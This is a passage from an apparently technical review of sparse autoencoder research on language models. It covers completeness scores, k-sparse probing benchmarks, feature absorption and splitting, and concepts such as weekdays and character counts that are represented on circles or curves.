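Completeness uses entropy, a measure of how evenly importance is spread. If p_i is feature i's share of the total importance for a concept, then

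C = 1 + Σ_i p_i log p_i

where the base of the logarithm is the number of features. Take an SAE with 10,000 features, and suppose that ten of them are equally important for past tense and the rest are irrelevant. Each p_i is 0.1, and the logarithm of 0.1 to base 10,000 is −0.25, so the sum is 10 × 0.1 × (−0.25) = −0.25 and completeness is 0.75. If one feature has all the importance, its logarithm is 0 and completeness is 1. If all 10,000 features share it equally, each logarithm is −1 and completeness is 0.

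Completeness is a lenient measure, since even 100 equally important features would score 0.5. The score also depends on the size of the dictionary. Ten equally important features out of 100 would get the same score, so completeness is a poor way to compare a small representation with a large one.

Completeness can also be well below 1 when the saturation point is a single feature. If 100 of the 10,000 features are exact copies of one feature that predicts tense perfectly, a probe that penalises squared weights spreads its weight evenly over the copies, and completeness is 0.5. A 1-sparse probe would still predict tense perfectly from any one of them. The k-sparse experiment therefore adds to the other scores, because it tests how few features are enough, whereas completeness reflects how many a full probe uses.

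### What the experiment found

The best single features fell well short of the full probes in both models. SSAEs generally had the highest MCC of the unsupervised methods, and Top-K SAEs also did well. The public SAEs performed about as well as the best ordinary SAEs trained on the grammar's sentences, and they recovered past tense much better, especially in Gemma. Training on text about the right concepts therefore gave no consistent advantage.

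Correlation between the two concepts in the training data lowered scores less than one might expect. Scores for the full probes and the SpADE SAEs stayed fairly steady until the correlation passed 0.5. Scores for the SSAEs held up until it reached 1, where the training data no longer distinguish the two concepts.

Every type of SAE scored high on informativeness and explicitness, meaning that simple probes could recover the concepts from the SAE features. Disentanglement was also high, as most features mattered for only one of the four concepts. Completeness was relatively low because each concept was spread over many features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the SAEs recover the concepts up to an invertible linear map (the matrix L in the theory of Lachapelle and co-authors), but do not represent each concept with a single feature.

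To find out how many features a concept needs, they trained k-sparse probes on features chosen by L1-regularised regression. In Gemma, the correlation began to level off at around ten features for Top-K SAEs, SpADE SAEs, SSAEs and the public SAE. At that point, these probes had recovered most of the performance of a full probe on the residual stream. Probes on ReLU SAEs were still improving between 10 and 50 features. Probes on neurons also needed more than ten, as Mueller and colleagues had expected.

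At the same k, Top-K SAEs and SSAEs recovered the concepts better than neurons did, but ReLU SAEs didn't. The methods' ranking hardly changed for k up to 50, so comparing them at a single value of k would usually have identified the same best method.

Pythia's curves also tended to level off at around ten. The main difference was that its neurons did far better than Gemma's.

### Why the ReLU autoencoders kept improving

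The ReLU SAEs in this experiment were barely sparse, so their results don't establish that ReLU SAEs are a bad design. For Pythia, the Top-K SAE's 128 active features were 2.4% of its dictionary, which implies a total of about 5,300. If the ReLU SAE had the same size, more than 2,000 of its features were active on a typical input, about four times the number of coordinates in the residual stream. Training that allows so many active features does little to concentrate a concept in a few of them.

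The public SAE for Pythia supports this explanation. It is also a ReLU SAE, but only 0.2% of its features are active, and Mueller and colleagues describe its results as broadly similar to those for Gemma, where the public SAE levelled off near ten. The strength of the penalty and the training data therefore probably matter more than the ReLU. Shi and colleagues describe related experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, in which SAEs with too many active features learned degenerate mixtures of the true ones, while those with too few merged correlated features.

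Density can't be the whole explanation, though. On Pythia, the SpADE SAE had 33–41% of its features active, nearly as many as the ReLU SAE, yet the reported results show no sign that it shared the ReLU SAE's problem. This may be because SpADE's activations always add up to 1. If hundreds of features are active, most must be very weak, and a few strong ones could still represent the concept.

Good reconstruction also does not guarantee that a concept is easy to read. On Gemma, the ReLU SAE reproduced about 99% of the variance in the activation vectors and the Top-K SAE only about 78%, yet the Top-K SAE gave better results at every k. The information it lost evidently included little of what distinguishes science from fantasy or past from present.

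The strong results for SSAEs are harder to interpret because Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, as the theory behind SSAEs recommends, and the other SAEs on the middle layer. The other types did worse on the final layer in pilot experiments, so each type was probably near its best. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the layer, and a concept may be easier to read from a few units in the final layer.

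### Why neurons did better in the smaller model

Mueller and colleagues suggest that Pythia's neurons did well because ten neurons are a larger share of a smaller layer. Ten is 2% of Pythia's 512 coordinates and 0.4% of Gemma's 2,304.

This probably explains only part of the difference. For a concept spread evenly over a layer, the formula √(k/d) predicts a correlation of about 0.14 for the best ten neurons in Pythia and 0.07 in Gemma. Both are far too low for a probe to work well. In Pythia, these concepts must therefore be spread much less evenly across neurons, or be subject to much less interference, than the formula assumes.

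The sentences may reduce interference. They come from a limited set of templates and word lists, so the activation vectors vary in far fewer ways than on ordinary text. A neuron that responds to both science and cookery appears to respond only to science when no sentence mentions cooking. For the same reason, ten features might not be enough to recognise science in a collection of web pages, where a probe must distinguish it from many more things.

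Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they used a narrow range of text and only four concepts. All four concepts are also categorical. A concept that comes in degrees, such as how formal a sentence is, might need a different number of features.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares three authors with this study, is about the weaknesses of that study's metrics. The researchers built artificial representations whose relation to the true factors they knew exactly, and checked whether the standard scores described them correctly. Every score failed in at least one common situation.

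MCC can be too high when the factors are correlated. In the example of two neurons that each mix tense with a nuisance, each neuron's correlation with tense is 0.71. If tense and the nuisance had a correlation of 0.9, that figure would rise to 0.97, even though the neurons would be just as mixed. Mueller and colleagues test on sentences in which their four concepts are uncorrelated, which prevents this error among those concepts.

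Searching for the best match can also inflate MCC. Joshi and colleagues obtained an MCC of 0.83 from pure noise when they used half as many features as examples and as many factors as features. They advise against trusting the score when the number of features exceeds a tenth of the number of examples. Mueller and colleagues choose from about 5,300 features using the training set, which is much larger than the test set. Searching on the 1,007 test sentences would have far exceeded that limit.

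MCC can also be too low. Joshi and colleagues encoded each factor in several units, none of which was enough on its own. As the number of units per factor rose from two to ten, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, even though all the units together determined every factor. The SAEs in Mueller and colleagues' experiment may be another example, since their single features scored poorly while small groups of features did well.

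A more serious concern is that a high disentanglement score is weak evidence that the features are pure. When Joshi and colleagues created more units than factors and made every unit a mixture of the factors, the score should have stayed low, but it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten. Their numbers don't carry over directly to the SAEs, because their factors were continuous and the SAEs have more than a thousand features for each of the four concepts, far beyond the range they tested.

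Even a correct score would cover only the labeled concepts. A feature that responded to both fantasy and legal contracts would count as perfectly disentangled here, because none of the sentences comes from a contract. The finding that most features respond to one concept means only that they respond to at most one of the four labeled concepts.

The low completeness scores and the k-sparse curves don't depend on that claim. Both indicate that the autoencoders spread these concepts over several features, but not why they do so.

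### What the ten features might be

One possibility is that the concepts really have several dimensions, which Mueller and colleagues suggest would not be surprising given how much science and positive sentiment vary. The full probes show that a single direction is enough to tell science sentences from the rest. But science sentences could still differ from one another in several ways, and an SAE, which has to reconstruct those differences too, might give each one its own feature.

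Another possibility is feature splitting by wording, as in an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) where a punctuation feature splits into features for commas, periods and question marks. There are many wordings to split on, since most of the grammar rules that produce words have more than ten options.

A simplified case shows how closely such splitting could imitate the result. Suppose every positive sentence contains exactly one of ten equally common positive words, each word has its own SAE feature, and a third of the sentences are positive. A probe that adds up the features would correlate with positive sentiment at 0.26 using one feature, 0.63 using five, 0.93 using nine and 1 using all ten. It would stop improving at ten features because there are ten positive words. In the real sentences, several words can express the sentiment at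 once, so the curve would be smoother and might level off sooner.

A related problem is absorption. Shi and colleagues explain that a feature for a general concept can fail to activate on some inputs that contain the concept, because a more specific feature activates instead. These gaps are easy to miss because the inputs that activate the general feature most strongly still appear to match the concept. A probe would then need the general feature plus one more feature for every gap.

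Imperfect selection could also raise the number of features needed. It can't explain why one feature was not enough, because the search for MCC checks every feature. But it could affect where the curve levels off, since mean difference overtook regression on Pythia near the reported saturation point.

SAEs tend to learn different features in different training runs, which adds some uncertainty. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that theory also predicts this. In an earlier experiment with artificial grammars, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon and Krueger, 2024) found that SAE performance was highly sensitive to training choices. Mueller and colleagues trained each SAE with three random seeds, which shows how much the scores vary between runs but not what a differently designed SAE would find.

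### Tests that could separate the explanations

The simplest check is to record which of the ten features are active on each sentence. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes split features as active on almost entirely separate sets of inputs, and feature families as groups whose members tend to be active together and may represent different aspects of one concept. If one of the ten features is active only on sentences with "praised" and another only on sentences with "endorsed", the SAE has split positive sentiment by wording. If most of the ten are active on most positive sentences, it is more plausible that positive sentiment has several dimensions, although the features could also be near copies of one another.

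In a stronger test, a researcher could choose the features and train the probe on sentences that use half of the positive words, then test the probe on sentences that use the other half. The probe should still work on the new sentences if its features represent aspects of positive sentiment, but not if they represent individual words. The full probe needs the same test because it may also have learned a list of words.

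Researchers could also vary the length of the grammar's word lists. Using the public SAEs, which need no retraining, they could measure the saturation point on sentences generated from lists of five, ten and 20 words per sentiment. If the saturation point rose with list length, the count of ten would reflect the grammar more than the model. If it stayed near ten, wording would be an unlikely explanation.

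Searching every pair of features would check the selection method. A dictionary of 5,300 features has about 14 million pairs, but the search needs no probe training because the best correlation each pair can achieve can be calculated from three simple correlations. If some pair did nearly as well as the ten features that regression chose, the reported saturation point would be too high.

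## Benchmarks: reading concepts from a few sparse autoencoder features

The controlled experiment covered 11 concepts in template-generated sentences. SAE designers need a test that covers many more concepts in ordinary text, and they have also settled on k-sparse probing.

Benchmarks can't rely on how accurately a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations from a few active features. SAEs are trained to do this, but a useless SAE could do it perfectly. With an infinitely large dictionary, it could have a separate feature for every possible activation vector and activate exactly one each time. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for features they expected a good dictionary to contain, such as one for sentiment.

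### From one-feature probes to a standard score

Gao and colleagues collected 61 datasets with yes/no labels. For each dataset, they fitted a separate probe to every SAE feature. Each probe had one weight w and a constant b, and estimated the probability of "yes" as

p = σ(w z_i + b)

where z_i is the value of feature i and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They scored each probe by its average loss,

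−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and kept the score of the best feature. A probe that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect one has a loss of 0.

Top-K SAEs generally scored better than ReLU SAEs, and both did much better than single neurons of the residual stream. The scores of GPT-4 SAEs improved throughout training, even though training used no labels. However, Gao and colleagues point out that the test makes strong assumptions about which features are natural. A poor score could mean the SAE missed a concept or the model doesn't use it. *SPARC* (2025), which applied one-feature probes to 432 image tasks, warns that differences in loss need not reflect how interpretable or useful a representation is.

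*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that includes k-sparse probing as one of its eight scores. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types to compare. The probing tasks are 35 yes/no questions about texts from five datasets, covering people's professions, the category and sentiment of product reviews, the language of a document, the programming language of code and the topic of news articles. For each question, the benchmark averages each feature over the tokens of a text, then selects the k features whose averages differ most between "yes" and "no" texts. Karvonen and colleagues used k = 1, 2 and 5 but focused on k = 1, because a single feature per concept would be easiest for people to interpret.

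All the SAEs clearly beat probes on residual-stream neurons, which scored about 0.65 in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. But the SAEs' scores differed little across designs, sizes and levels of sparsity. At the usual levels of sparsity, the best were Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation vector by itself. The highest one-feature scores came from large ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active features. These SAEs were still sparse, because their dictionaries had 65,000 features, whereas the ReLU SAEs in the controlled experiment had almost half of their features active.

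### What a difference in score means

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the benchmark five times on the same public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The results give both the score and its noise:

| Probing test | Mean accuracy | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAEBench tasks, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
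| Original SAEBench tasks, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Later version with 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Later version with 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |

On the original tasks, four extra features raised accuracy by 13 points, far more than the noise, so one feature was not enough on ordinary text either. The gain was under four points in the later version, which uses other datasets and fits its probes differently, so the benefit depends heavily on the test.

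Noise matters more when researchers compare similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. On the original one-feature test, a different variant scored best with each seed. The 113-dataset version could detect small differences between the variants at k = 1 and k = 5, and was the most reliable of the concept-based scores in the audit. Two other SAEBench scores, which measure how removing features affects a probe, could get worse as an SAE trained longer.

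Chanin also tested whether a high score means that an SAE has learned the right features, using artificial activation vectors built from 16,384 known directions. SAEs whose features matched those directions more closely tended to have better probing scores. But when probes used 16 features, almost every trained SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99 on single directions that it had room to learn, even though the average similarity between its features and the true directions ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match.

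The one-feature score remains in use. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), from October, reports it alongside other SAEBench scores.

### Whether SAE features make better classifiers

If SAE features correspond to real concepts, they might also help researchers build better probes. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the data. Lachapelle and co-authors' theory predicts such an advantage when examples are scarce, the task depends on few factors, and the units match those factors.

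Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 yes/no datasets, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. The tasks included deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features whose mean activations at the last token of the text differed most between the two classes. The study compared these probes with logistic regression, regression on the main directions of variance, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network, all of which used the ordinary activation vector.

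With so many SAEs available, some would beat the other methods on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined two practitioners, one choosing among the five ordinary methods and the other choosing among those five and SAE probes. Each picked the method that did best on validation data, and the researchers then compared the two choices on the test data. This doesn't work when the validation data are misleading, so for noisy labels and shifted data the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

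| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, with slightly lower average performance |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Imbalanced data | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
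| Shifted data | Test examples translated or otherwise altered, in eight datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

The second practitioner sometimes chose SAE probes, for as many as 40 datasets in some conditions, but this did not improve average performance. Using more features generally helped, which is another sign that these concepts don't fit into one or two features.

A single feature that detects a phrase well can fail when the data shifts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The feature did not activate at all on the French phrase and activated less on translations into other languages than on the English, so it was detecting the English words rather than the concept they express.

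An earlier study by Bricken and co-authors found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used features this way on 60 datasets, the share of wins for SAE probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a competing probe that could also combine information from all the tokens.

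*Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from those used in training. The probes needed little compute and worked very well. Because of this and parallel work, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being.

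These experiments tested together the assumptions that SAE features match the model's concepts and that a classifier restricted to a few such concepts would generalise better. The second assumption could be false even for a perfect dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that using the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probes. With plenty of data, a full probe gains nothing from a change of basis, and an SAE loses some information when it encodes the activation vector. The results are strong evidence against using current SAEs to build more accurate detectors, but weaker evidence about whether SAE features correspond to concepts.

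### Detecting a concept and inspecting a probe

A probe on the full representation may detect a concept more accurately than one that uses only a few SAE features, but using fewer features may make it easier to see what the predictions depend on.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that helped separate human writing from ChatGPT text, with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. They found that the AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop, so a probe could do well without detecting anything about style. For a dataset of headlines from the Obama years, the best feature responded to strings of numbers.

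Another feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences and often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the original label on 25%. On those sentences, the single feature matched the majority verdict more often than a 128-feature probe, which matched it more often than logistic regression. That comparison favours any classifier that follows the original labels less closely, because the original label counts as wrong on all of these sentences. It doesn't show that the feature is better at detecting ungrammatical sentences, and the three classifiers were about equally accurate across all the sentences.

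In both cases, ordinary logistic regression could have led to the same discovery. The researchers could have run the logistic regression probe on a large collection of text and looked at what activated it most. SAE features are still somewhat more convenient, because public databases already describe many of them and a probe that uses several features can be broken down into parts. The descriptions aren't always right, though. A feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

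### How a general feature loses some of its cases

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B that appeared to mean "starts with S". It identified words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A feature for variants of the word "short" activated instead. The researchers called this feature absorption because the specific feature had absorbed part of the general one.

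The pressure for sparsity encourages this whenever one concept implies another. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. The model represents the word "short" as a + b. An SAE can rebuild this vector in two ways:

- It can activate one feature for a and another for b, each with a value of 1. The activations add up to 2.
- It can give the "short" feature the combined direction (a + b)/√2 and activate it alone with a value of √2. The activations then add up to only 1.41.

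Both ways rebuild the vector exactly, but the combined feature has the lower penalty. The general feature works as before on other words that start with S, so the SAE lowers the penalty by leaving that feature inactive only on "short".

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small experiment with four known features. A general feature was present in 25% of the inputs and a specific one in 5%. The SAE recovered all the features perfectly when they occurred independently, but when the specific feature occurred only with the general one, the SAE's general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present. A probe using only the SAE's general feature would then detect 80% of the inputs that contain the general feature, giving an F1 score of 0.89, and adding the SAE's specific feature would let it detect the other 20%.

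In Gemma, the researchers tested whether the "short" feature carried the missing information. They asked the model for the first letter of the word and set the feature to zero, which strongly reduced the model's preference for S. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the first-letter information in the feature had caused the reduction.

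Absorption is harder to spot than ordinary feature splitting. In one SAE, an ordinary split divided "starts with L" into one feature for capital L and another for lowercase l. The split showed up as a jump in a k-sparse probe's F1 score when k rose from one to two, and both features were easy to understand.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. In SAEBench, absorption also got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, although only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. These dictionaries did not show the recovery that the atomic theory predicts, in which a broad concept regains a single feature once the dictionary is large enough.

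Not every missed case fits this account. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) re-examined first-letter features in 36 of the SAEBench SAEs. For each letter, it took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The feature for B also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so its meaning was closer to "B near the start". In one SAE, the feature for S missed 682 tokens that start with S, and a feature for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them. The "st" feature also responded to "estanding", so it wasn't just a narrower version of "starts with S". A one-feature probe may miss cases because the SAE groups tokens differently than the human labels do.

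### When one feature does the work of several

The same geometric study looked for the number of features that best identified each of 15 concepts (ten image classes and five levels of star rating in restaurant and business reviews). It counted an input as positive only when all the chosen features were active, rather than using a weighted sum of the features.

With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts had their best F1 score with several features. In one SAE, using five features raised the score for pictures of tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. A single ReLU feature divides the space of activation vectors with one flat boundary. The boundaries of several features can together mark off a region, which makes it possible to pick out a concept that lies between others. No linear probe on the original activations could do this perfectly.

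Yet for 12 of the 15 concepts, the best score across both types of SAE came from a single Top-K feature. A Top-K SAE keeps only the largest activations, so whether a feature is active also depends on the other features' activations, which add boundaries to the region where it is active. One Top-K feature may therefore look like a simple detector even though computing it involves the whole dictionary. Gao and colleagues avoided this complication by probing each feature's value before the Top-K step. Whether a concept needs one feature or several depends partly on how the SAE selects active features.

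### Specific features that are weaker detectors

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a feature can be more specific to a concept without detecting it better. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activation vectors from two models of satellite images. One of these models, AlphaEarth, uses a vector of 64 numbers to describe each piece of land ten metres across. They compared individual numbers from the vectors, and individual SAE features, with maps of 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland. They counted a match when the AUROC was at least 0.65, including cases where low activation indicated the concept.

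A typical number in the original vector matched 12 of the 20 groups. In a Matryoshka SAE, 88% of the features that carried any information about the maps matched at most one group, and most of those matched none. For each group, Benson and colleagues compared the most specific matching feature with the most specific matching number. The chosen SAE features matched only their own group, but their average AUROC was 0.75, versus 0.84 for the chosen numbers.

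Sparsity explains much of the difference in specificity. Suppose a feature is always zero outside a concept and active on a share r of the places where the concept occurs. Its AUROC is then

0.5 + r/2

so it must be active on at least 30% of those places to reach 0.65. The average SAE feature was active on only 1.6% of all places, so most features could match few groups or none.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained an SAE with random, fixed feature directions. Only the part that chose how strongly to activate each feature could learn. The random directions made this SAE much worse at reconstructing the vectors, leaving 22% of the variance unexplained instead of 2.7%. But its features appeared about as specific as those of the fully trained SAE, with almost the same share (89%) matching at most one group.

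This also affects benchmarks for language models. Chanin cites work by Korznikov and co-authors in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with random features matched trained ones on sparse probing. An SAE can therefore score well because it offers many sparse features to choose from, even if it hasn't learned the model's own concepts. Outperforming individual neurons is not enough evidence that it has, so a benchmark should also include an SAE with random directions as a baseline.

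### Features that duplicate one another

A one-feature probe can't show how many other features represent the same concept. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that a useful dictionary must meet conditions on its whole set of features, including one feature per concept and one concept per feature. They found that many SAEs fall short of these conditions in the features that matter most.

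Zhang and Wang measured a feature's dominance by its share of the total activation on an input. In a typical sparse autoencoder (SAE), the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of the total. In some SAEs, they accounted for more than 30%. The most dominant features were harder to interpret and more likely to have near-duplicates (features with almost the same direction). An average that counts every feature equally can hide these problems, because a few dominant features have little effect on it. Zhang and Wang therefore recommend checking those features separately before using an SAE to explain a model's behaviour.

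A model may use features differently even when they respond to the same property. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studied how Pythia-70M chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". It found that more features marked plural nouns than affected the choice of verb when those features were changed. A probe could therefore identify plural nouns accurately from a single feature that has no effect on the verb.

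## Geometric studies: concepts that occupy more than one dimension

Some concepts may not be one-dimensional, which is the strongest objection to looking for one unit per concept. A single direction is enough to separate plural from singular nouns, however many SAE features respond to them. But a network may arrange the seven days of the week in a way that no single direction can reproduce.

### Features that do not break into smaller ones

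A concept can take up two dimensions and still consist of two one-dimensional parts. A layer might store a city's latitude along one direction and its longitude along another, for example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a definition that excludes such cases. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a point in a small space to every input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of that space splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

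- The feature is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- The feature is a mixture, meaning that on some share of the inputs b stays at zero and only a varies, and these inputs form a group apart from the rest. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction and only one was active at a time.

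A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely a two-dimensional cloud of points meets each one. To test for separability, they rotate the cloud through many angles, estimate the mutual information between its two coordinates at each angle, and keep the lowest value. A circle scores well above zero at every angle, because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other. To test for mixtures, they look for the narrow straight band that contains the largest share of the points. A high share suggests that one direction is often inactive.

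Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find candidate irreducible features. Two SAE features could span a plane, but both would have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE is therefore likely to learn many features that point in different directions within the plane. The researchers grouped features with similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and ran both tests on the result. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on the two tests combined. Few other high-scoring groups were interpretable. The researchers could not tell whether irreducible features are rare or their method misses them.

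### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a layer places the seven days at equal angles around a circle of radius one, starting with Monday at zero.

| Day | First coordinate (cosine) | Second coordinate (sine) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

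The cosine is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. It takes only four values, so a probe that uses only the cosine can identify the right day at most four times in seven. The sine takes seven different values, but it puts Thursday between Monday and Tuesday. Its two closest days are also only 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 in the plane, so a little noise would cause errors. No other single direction separates the days better.

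The second coordinate also makes calendar arithmetic simple. Adding two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. The cosine alone is not enough, because Thursday and Friday have the same cosine, but the days two days later, Saturday and Sunday, have different ones.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use such circles by giving them prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers found a plane in which the starting days lay on a circle, and moved the activation's position in that plane to the point for a different day. They set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the prompts, so that no other copy of the day could influence the answer. In early layers, this shifted the model's preference toward the new day's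 answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about that day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

The plane from the SAE group worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the prompts. It also transferred better between layers. A circle fitted to the prompts at layer 8 had almost no effect at layer 6, while the SAE plane from layer 8 still worked there.

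GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only eight of the 49 weekday problems, about as many as it would by guessing. The shape of a representation therefore doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

### A curve for counting characters

To continue a text with a fixed line width, a language model has to track the number of characters since the last line break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the character count (R² = 0.985). This fit alone does not establish that the count lies along one direction.

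But when the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. The curve has one intrinsic dimension, but capturing 95% of the variance among the averages took six linear dimensions. The researchers also found ten features in a learned dictionary that together covered the curve. Each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and about two were active at a time.

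The six dimensions affect what the model does. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count, within those dimensions only, changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the subspace substantially harmed performance only where the next token was a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a straight line would work less well than a curve. First, a straight line would need very long vectors for the largest counts to keep all 150 counts far enough apart to withstand noise. A curve can separate neighbouring counts while keeping all the vectors about the same length. Second, a curve makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. Some of the model's attention heads (the parts that pass information between tokens) rotate one curve to line up with the other at a small offset, so the match is strongest just before the line of text is full.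 If the count and the width had only one dimension each, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product has no natural threshold.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* supports the link between the curve and the task. In a small transformer trained to predict line breaks, the paper found that the curve emerged just as predictions became accurate, and that removing the curve's subspace did more harm as the curve took shape. The exact shape may matter less. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fine-tuned a model to place its counts on an idealised helix. The resulting line-breaking error was 7.3 characters, compared with 8.4 when the target was an evenly spaced line. Fine-tuning on the task itself reduced the error to 4.6 but barely moved the model's counts closer to the helix.

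### How ordinary SAEs divide up a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE could represent a curved concept:

- In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the space around the curve, and the same features are active everywhere along it. Two or three features might represent every weekday.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, so Monday and Tuesday activate different features.
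- In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches, and no small group is enough to rebuild the whole curve.

They trained five types of SAE on layer 19, a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and looked at concepts such as weekdays, years, colours and temperature. For each concept, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions that the concept occupied, which indicates dilution. Individual weekday features often responded to a single day. Some year features responded to a decade, while others responded to a final digit and so became active once every ten years.

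A k-sparse probe can overstate how many dimensions a concept has. If an SAE gives each weekday its own feature, a probe for "this is a weekday" needs seven features, even though the days lie in a plane.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* gives two mathematical reasons for this splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) first show that if an SAE may activate fewer features than a concept has dimensions, the number of features it needs grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. For example, if the concept is a full circle and the SAE may activate only one feature at a time, with no negative values, the worst error with N evenly spaced features is sin(π/N). Keeping the error within 10% then requires 32 features, and within 1% requires 315. Two coordinates that can be positive or negative would represent the circle with no error.

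They also show that a penalty on total activation favours extra features even when two would be enough. As in feature absorption, using one feature that points straight at a vector incurs a smaller penalty than combining two, so the penalty keeps favouring features that point between the existing ones. This second result applies to SAEs that penalise total activation, not to Top-K SAEs.

### Replacing single features with small subspaces

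If sparsity causes the splitting, one remedy is to apply sparsity to groups of coordinates instead of individual ones. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE divides its code into groups, keeps the groups with the largest overall activation, and lets every coordinate within them vary freely. A penalty also shrinks unneeded dimensions within each group.

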